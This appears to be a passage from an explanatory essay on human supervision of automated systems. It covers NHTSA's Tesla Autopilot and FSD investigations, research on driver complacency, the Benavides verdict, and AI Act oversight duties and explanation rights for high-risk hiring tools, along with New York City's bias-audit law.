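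These figures come only from crashes and leave out every time a driver noticed the problem and took over, so they don't measure how often drivers fail to supervise Autopilot. However, many of the drivers who crashed had enough time to prevent the crash or make it less severe.

The drivers had also met Tesla's requirements for staying engaged, as the software measured them. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on the driver were too weak for a system that did so much of the driving. The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part.

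### The December 2023 recall

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles because Autopilot's controls might not prevent misuse. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* notes that Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall voluntarily. The remedy was a software update that Tesla sent over the air. The table lists the update's five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes.

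| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers may not realise that Autosteer is off | Optional setting that starts Autopilot with one pull of the lever and switches off cruise control together with Autosteer |
| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention requirements near traffic lights and signs |
| Drivers may stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot starts | More monitoring in the first moments |
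| Drivers may disengage from driving | One-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether a cabin camera is available |
| Warnings may be hard to notice | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

Tesla left the first setting off by default in cars already on the road. Owners had to find it in a menu, and NHTSA's testers could change it while driving. As with Claude Code's effort setting, the default probably determined how the product worked for most people.

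The update reached 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8 per cent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). OpenClaw users had to update by themselves, and many installations remained vulnerable. Tesla largely solved that problem, but a high installation rate only shows that drivers have the new software.

In April 2024, only months after the remedy, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a second one into whether the remedy worked (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). The agency had already found 20 crashes in updated cars: nine frontal crashes, six on slippery roads and five after an accidental override. None had caused a reported injury.

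Twenty crashes are too few to show whether the update reduced the crash rate, especially when we don't know how far the updated cars had driven with Autopilot on. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the remedy. It also tested cars with the cabin camera covered and found no difference in when the old and new software began their warnings. This is stronger evidence than the crash count that the remedy's change to the warnings was ineffective, at least for drivers who cover the camera.

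Philip Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Transport Topics (*NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*) that Tesla had tried to get away with "the least possible remedy". The optional setting supports his view, though the suspensions and stricter checks were more than cosmetic. Digital Trends' timeline, which runs to October 2026, lists no outcome for the second investigation.

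### FSD in fog and glare

A separate inquiry concerns whether FSD warns drivers when its cameras lose a clear view. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras alone. It added software meant to detect poor visibility and alert the driver.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until just before impact, or both. Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's analysis suggested the update might have affected three of the nine.

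A driver can see fog or glare but cannot tell how much it impairs the cameras. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) says that the drivers in these crashes may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD or that they needed to intervene. NHTSA also asks Tesla why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla may have had a good reason, such as too many false alarms, but a driver looking at the road is more likely to miss a silent yellow message.

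Tesla's advertising makes the driver's decision harder. NHTSA's letter quotes a company post claiming that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In December 2025, a user asked whether he could text while using FSD, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Texting while driving is illegal in nearly every US state. A driver who believed these posts would use the system in the conditions that NHTSA is investigating.

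In March 2026 NHTSA moved the inquiry to a more advanced stage and extended it to about 3.2 million vehicles. This stage often comes before a recall, but NHTSA had not announced one by October 2026. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all poor-visibility crashes consistently, so there may have been more than nine. Another inquiry, opened in October 2025, concerns traffic violations by cars using FSD.

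On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove into a closed section of a California freeway, hit a parked patrol car and seriously injured two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or established why the car failed to stop. If his account is correct, the driver monitoring failed too. Since 2024 Tesla has monitored drivers mainly with a cabin camera, but its manual says the camera monitoring doesn't work in poor light or if sunglasses hide the driver's eyes.

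### Why drivers stop watching

Automation complacency develops because watching a reliable system is usually unnecessary. Suppose a system needs the driver's help once every 5,000 miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year with it must intervene two or three times a year. If the company makes the system ten times as reliable, she must intervene only about once every four years. The car is safer as long as she still intervenes successfully, but she has less practice and less reason to expect trouble.

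In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Ian Reagan and colleagues studied how quickly drivers' attention declines. Working with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, they lent cars to 20 volunteers in Massachusetts for about a month and filmed them driving. Ten drove a Volvo that could control its speed and stay in its lane, and ten drove a Range Rover that could only control its speed.

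After a month, drivers using the Volvo's combined system were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the beginning. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. Ten drivers is a small sample, and these cars are older than Tesla's current models. But the study followed the same people over time, so it is hard to attribute the increase to careless people choosing automated cars.

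Alexandra Mueller and colleagues at IIHS (2024) gave a Tesla Model 3 to 14 people who had never used Autopilot. In roughly 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers received 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. About half came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, because the car measured force on the wheel, not whether the driver was watching the road. The drivers learned to respond before the warnings escalated. So warnings can change what people do, but a driver who nudges the wheel at the right moment may still be thinking about something else.

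A short lapse matters at highway speed. Seventy miles an hour is 31.3 metres per second, so during a two-second glance at a phone the car travels

31.3 × 2 ≈ 63 metres.

If the driver then takes another 1.5 seconds to understand the situation and press the brake, the car travels a further 47 metres before it starts to slow down.

### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla says that the driver is responsible for the car at all times and that its technology makes driving safer. Its *Vehicle Safety Report* for the third quarter of 2025 lists one crash per 6.36 million miles for Teslas using Autopilot technology and one per 993,000 miles for Teslas not using it. Tesla's figure for all cars in the United States was one per 702,000 miles.

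The comparison between Teslas with Autopilot on and those with it off is misleading because people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile than on city streets. A fair comparison would use the same kinds of road, similar weather and similar drivers.

Comparisons with other cars also depend on what counts as a crash. NHTSA says Tesla's published rates typically count crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, such as seat-belt tensioners. Airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police. Suppose two groups of cars each have one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles. If the first group's maker counts only crashes in which airbags deploy, it will report one per 2.8 million miles, and its cars will look more than five times as safe. The effect on Tesla's figures may be smaller, since Tesla also counts crashes that set off the other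 devices.

Tesla also misses some severe crashes, for example when a car has no mobile signal or the impact breaks its antenna. Because of these problems, Tesla's figures cannot show whether Autopilot makes driving safer or more dangerous, and drivers cannot correct them without the company's data.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone. As he bent down to look for it, the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing next to it. According to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026), the crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

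Tesla blamed McGee, saying that he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control, and that no car of the time would have prevented the crash. McGee was plainly careless, and people also drop phones in cars without automation. According to *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, on the Marquette University Law School Faculty Blog, Tesla had won the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in which the driver had been drinking. But that driver had chosen to use Autopilot, while Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had not agreed to its use.

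In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gives Tesla's share of the compensation as $19.5 million for the Benavides estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

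Tesla asked the court to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or amend the judgment. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence more than supported the verdict. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla also cited a pretrial agreement that it claims caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. If the cap were based on Tesla's own share of the compensation, the total would fall to about $170 million.

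The case then went to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, so the verdict could still change. In September the plaintiffs argued that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had misled McGee about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November Tesla again blamed McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

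Dividing the blame makes sense, although one jury's percentages do not set a rule for other crashes. McGee could have left the phone on the floor or pulled over. Only Tesla could decide where Autopilot would switch on, how it checked the driver's attention and when it warned him. If the law blamed only the driver, the company would have less reason to improve the parts of the system that drivers cannot change.

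### Checking a written answer

Someone who asks a chatbot for legal advice usually has more time to check the output than a driver does. The answer does no harm until she acts on it, so she can wait a day and look things up. But most drivers know how to respond to a parked police car, whereas a tenant reading about eviction law may not recognise a mistake in the answer however long she studies it.

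Even people with the necessary knowledge don't always check an AI system's output. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for legal research and submitted a brief citing six court decisions that did not exist. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and the reply was yes. In June 2023 the judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000. A search in an ordinary legal database would have exposed the invented cases within minutes.

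It takes more skill to notice that a real case does not support the claim. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested AI research tools made for lawyers on more than 200 legal questions. The tools gave false information, or cited sources that did not support their claims, in 17 to 33 per cent of answers. These products have probably improved since then. But the tenant could look up a real case that the AI cited, confirm its name and date, and still not know that it had nothing to do with her eviction.

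## The EU AI Act: who must supervise what

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility in advance by giving providers and deployers separate duties to supervise an AI system. In the Key Largo case, by contrast, a Florida jury divided the blame between Tesla and the driver six years after the crash. People who use AI privately have none of the Act's supervision duties and only a few rights under it.

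The strictest duties apply to high-risk AI systems. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in products that already need a safety assessment, such as medical devices. An ordinary chatbot is usually not high-risk. Driver assistance is also mostly outside these duties, because the Act leaves cars to separate vehicle laws, which are supposed to adopt similar requirements later.

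### What the provider must supply

Suppose a software company sells a logistics company a tool that scores job applications from 0 to 100. The logistics company's recruiters then interview the applicants with the highest scores. The software company is the provider and the logistics company is the deployer.

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that state what the tool is for, how accurate it is, what input it needs and which known circumstances could make it harmful. The instructions must also help the employer interpret the scores. They might warn, for example, that the provider tested the tool only on applications in English and German. They do not have to include the model's weights, so the employer largely has to take the accuracy figure on trust.

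Under Article 14, the provider must design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively. Recruiters must be able to understand its limits, notice faults, overrule a score and stop the tool. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. Showing each score next to the full application would help them do so, while a bare ranked list of names would make it much harder.

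Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting and analysing data on the tool's performance after selling it, including data from deployers. This matters because the provider can compare data from many customers, while an employer sees only its own applicants. The Commission was going to impose a standard plan for this monitoring. It will now publish guidance and a voluntary template instead, by 2 September 2027, under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act.

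### What the employer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the deployer's duties in full. The table applies the main ones to the logistics company.

| Duty | What the company might do | What it needs from the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the instructions | Use the tool only for the jobs and languages it was designed for | Clear limits on its use |
| Assign competent people | Train two recruiters and let them overrule scores | An explanation of the scores and a way to change them |
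| Use suitable input data | Send complete, readable applications | A list of what the tool can and cannot read |
| Monitor the tool | Compare scores with recruiters' own judgments | Expected accuracy and known faults |
| Keep logs for at least six months | Save the records it controls | Logs with enough detail to be useful |
| Suspend use and report risks | Stop scoring and tell the provider and the authority | The cause, and evidence that a repair worked |
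| Inform the people affected | Tell applicants that a high-risk system helps with the decision | Confirmation that the tool is high-risk |

The duty about input data applies only as far as the company controls the data. The company controls which applications it sends, but not the data on which the provider trained the model. Like the participants in the Oxford medical trial, the company may not know which details the model needs unless told.

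Monitoring is difficult because recruiters mostly see the people the tool recommends. If the tool wrongly rejects a good applicant, nobody may ever open her application. The company could deal with this by reading a random sample of rejected applications. If 5 per cent of all rejections are mistakes, a sample of 60 has a

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

chance of including at least one. The recruiter still has to recognise the mistake when she reads it.

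Suppose she notices that applicants with foreign degrees get surprisingly low scores. She can copy 20 of their applications, change only the country of the degree and run the copies through the tool. If the scores rise, the company has good reason to think that the tool puts some applicants at an unfair disadvantage even when used as instructed. The company must then stop using the tool and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. If the report includes her paired applications, the provider can use them to reproduce the problem.

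She still cannot see the cause, and the logs may not help. The company only has to keep logs that are under its control, and a hosted tool may store the rest on the provider's servers. Article 26 therefore requires the company to act on what it can observe and leaves the diagnosis to the provider.

### Ranking applicants with an ordinary chatbot

The logistics company is in a worse position if it has a general chatbot rank the applications instead of using the specialised tool. Under Article 25, a business that changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk counts as the provider of the resulting system. The company could then be responsible for the accuracy, testing and design of a product whose internals it has never seen.

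The 2026 amendments clarify how a chatbot's original provider must help a customer that turns the chatbot into a high-risk system. The provider must share technical documentation, warn of known limitations and give targeted access for testing. It has no such obligation if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one, which it can easily do in its terms of use.

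This exception is fair to a chatbot company that never meant its product to select employees. It also means a small business could take on a provider's duties by accident, with no right to the information it would need to fulfil them. The business should read the chatbot's terms before pasting in job applications, and should not paste them in if the terms exclude this use.

### What a private user can ask for

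An applicant who uses a chatbot at home to improve her CV is not a deployer, so she does not have to monitor the chatbot, keep logs or report incidents. She also has no right to the instructions that Article 13 guarantees to deployers of high-risk systems.

Article 50 does give her a right to know that she is dealing with a machine. Providers must build a notice saying so into systems that interact directly with people, unless it is obvious. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm COBALT, confirms that these transparency duties still apply from 2 August 2026, despite delays to other parts of the Act. The notice need not name the model or its version, so it would not have helped anyone work out why Claude's answers got worse in 2025.

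Anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act can also complain to a market surveillance authority. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 85*, the authority must take such complaints into account. This does not give the complainant a right to an investigation or a decision. A wrong answer from an AI system is not in itself a breach of the Act, and a private user will rarely have evidence of what happened inside the system. The European Commission's *Recital 170* page says that a complaint does not replace other legal remedies, so someone who has suffered a loss may still be able to sue.

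Complaints about some products go to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The amendments give it sole responsibility for supervising most systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model (one that can perform many different tasks). The AI Office may investigate after an individual complains, but it does not have to. It must reply within four months if a national authority asks it to look into a case, but the amendments set no deadline for replying to individuals.

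### The right to an explanation

Article 86 lets a person affected by certain decisions ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if she has never used the system herself. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

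Suppose the logistics company rejects an applicant and explains that the tool gave her 41 points, mainly because it found no forklift certificate, and that nobody with fewer than 60 points got an interview. If she had attached the certificate as a scanned image, she would see the mistake and could ask a recruiter to look again.

The employer's explanation is less useful to the applicant if the tool marked her down because of a pattern in its training data. The employer relies on the provider for information about the tool, so if the provider has not disclosed the pattern, or has not discovered it, the employer can honestly give an explanation that leaves out the real cause. Having a language model write the explanation would not solve this, because a model's account of its reasoning may omit what influenced it.

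In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) wants people to use the two rights in sequence, first asking for an explanation and then complaining if it suggests that the company has broken the law. BEUC also wants companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons quickly if they refuse. This is sensible because an applicant who doesn't know why she was rejected has little to put in a complaint. But BEUC also expects explanations to reveal biased data or poor validation, which the wording of Article 86 doesn't require and many employers couldn't know about.

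The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already includes a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions. BEUC describes a woman who wanted a small amount of credit for a phone contract but had been rated financially unreliable by an algorithm. The company that held her data refused to explain the rating, partly on the grounds of trade secrecy. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the company had to explain intelligibly the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her.

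Article 86's right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, therefore expects its practical effect to be limited. It could still matter in recruitment, because the GDPR right mainly concerns fully automated decisions, while Article 86 also covers decisions a recruiter bases on an AI system's score.

### What regulators can inspect

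None of these rights lets a private user or an employer look inside a model, but the Commission can do so for general-purpose models. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate risks of very widespread harm, or to check whether its provider complies with the law when the documents the Office has obtained are not enough. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

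API access alone would be black-box access, which outside auditors of AI services already have. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported that draft rules also covered model weights and the infrastructure that hosts a model. With access to both, an expert could check whether the servers run the model that the provider documented.

For the systems it supervises directly, the AI Office can also enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order a company to explain its system. A company that refuses to cooperate can face daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover. An ordinary customer can ask for an explanation too, but may get only a reply from customer support.

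Even so, specialists can interpret only part of a model's internals, as Anthropic's work on Claude showed. The AI Office also needs enough specialists to use its powers. The amendments require that it receive adequate resources but do not specify how many staff or how much money.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The European Union published the Digital Omnibus on 24 July 2026, and it took effect three days later. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (Lewis Silkin, 2026) calls it the first formal set of amendments to the AI Act. Lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk systems mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

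| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Notice of AI, complaints and evaluation of general-purpose models (Articles 50, 85 and 92) | 2 August 2026 |
| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | 2 August 2026, but see the problem below |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment (including Articles 13, 14 and 26) | 2 December 2027 |
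| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The amendments left the wording of Articles 26 and 86 unchanged. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to help staff develop it, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 will be stricter for recruiters who oversee a high-risk tool, because it requires them to have the necessary competence, training and authority.

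Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Employers' duty to tell applicants about a high-risk tool starts then too. Before that date, a rejected applicant probably could not rely on Article 86, and she might not know that the employer had used such a tool.

Many older tools will be exempt from the new duties for longer. If a provider lawfully sells one copy of a recruitment tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The exemption also covers deployers, so an employer that buys the tool in 2029 may have no duties under Article 26. Hosted software changes often, and the employer would have to ask the provider whether an update significantly changed the design. High-risk systems intended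 for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, doubts that rules like Article 14 protect people. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies that require a person to oversee a government algorithm. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials must keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human input.

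Green argues that people are generally unable to oversee algorithms as these policies require. Research on Tesla and other driver assistance systems raises a similar concern about watching an automated system for long periods. Green also thinks the policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can defend a questionable algorithm by pointing to the official who approves each decision, and when the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that official.

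The same could happen at the logistics company. A recruiter who approves 400 scores in an afternoon has not really judged each one, but her name is on every approval. If the tool turns out to discriminate, her employer can say that a trained person had the authority to overrule it.

The AI Act relies on the provider of a hiring tool as well as the recruiter who uses it. The provider has to manage risks, examine its training data, test the tool's accuracy and monitor it after sale. If lawmakers dropped the requirement for human oversight, those duties would remain, but applicants would lose the person who can open an application and see that the tool has missed a certificate. A recruiter who catches only one mistake in five still helps some applicants.

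This reply answers the claim that human oversight is useless, but does not fully answer Green's point about blame. Providers of recruitment tools normally assess their own compliance, without an outside body, so the other safeguards may be weaker than they look. Article 26 also doesn't require the employer to measure how many errors its recruiters catch. Green proposes requiring government agencies to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before adopting it.

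A private employer could test whether its recruiters catch wrong scores by adding 40 invented applications with deliberately wrong scores to their normal work and counting the corrections. If the recruiters corrected only eight, the company would know it needed better checks, and it would be hard to blame a recruiter for missing the next error.

### New York City's rule for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, relies less on the recruiter. Employers may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

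For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates what share of each group scores above the median and compares it with the group that does best:

impact ratio = group's share above the median / highest group's share above the median.

If 40 per cent of women and 60 per cent of men score above the median, the ratio for women is about 0.67. The auditor does not need to see the weights to calculate this, and applicants can read the result without understanding the model. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The law also covers only bias by sex, race and ethnicity, while the EU's rules also cover accuracy and other risks.

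The city's law has another gap, which closely matches Green's objection. The law applies only if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that tells recruiters to give the score no more weight than an applicant's experience may not need an audit, even if the recruiters follow the score nearly every time.
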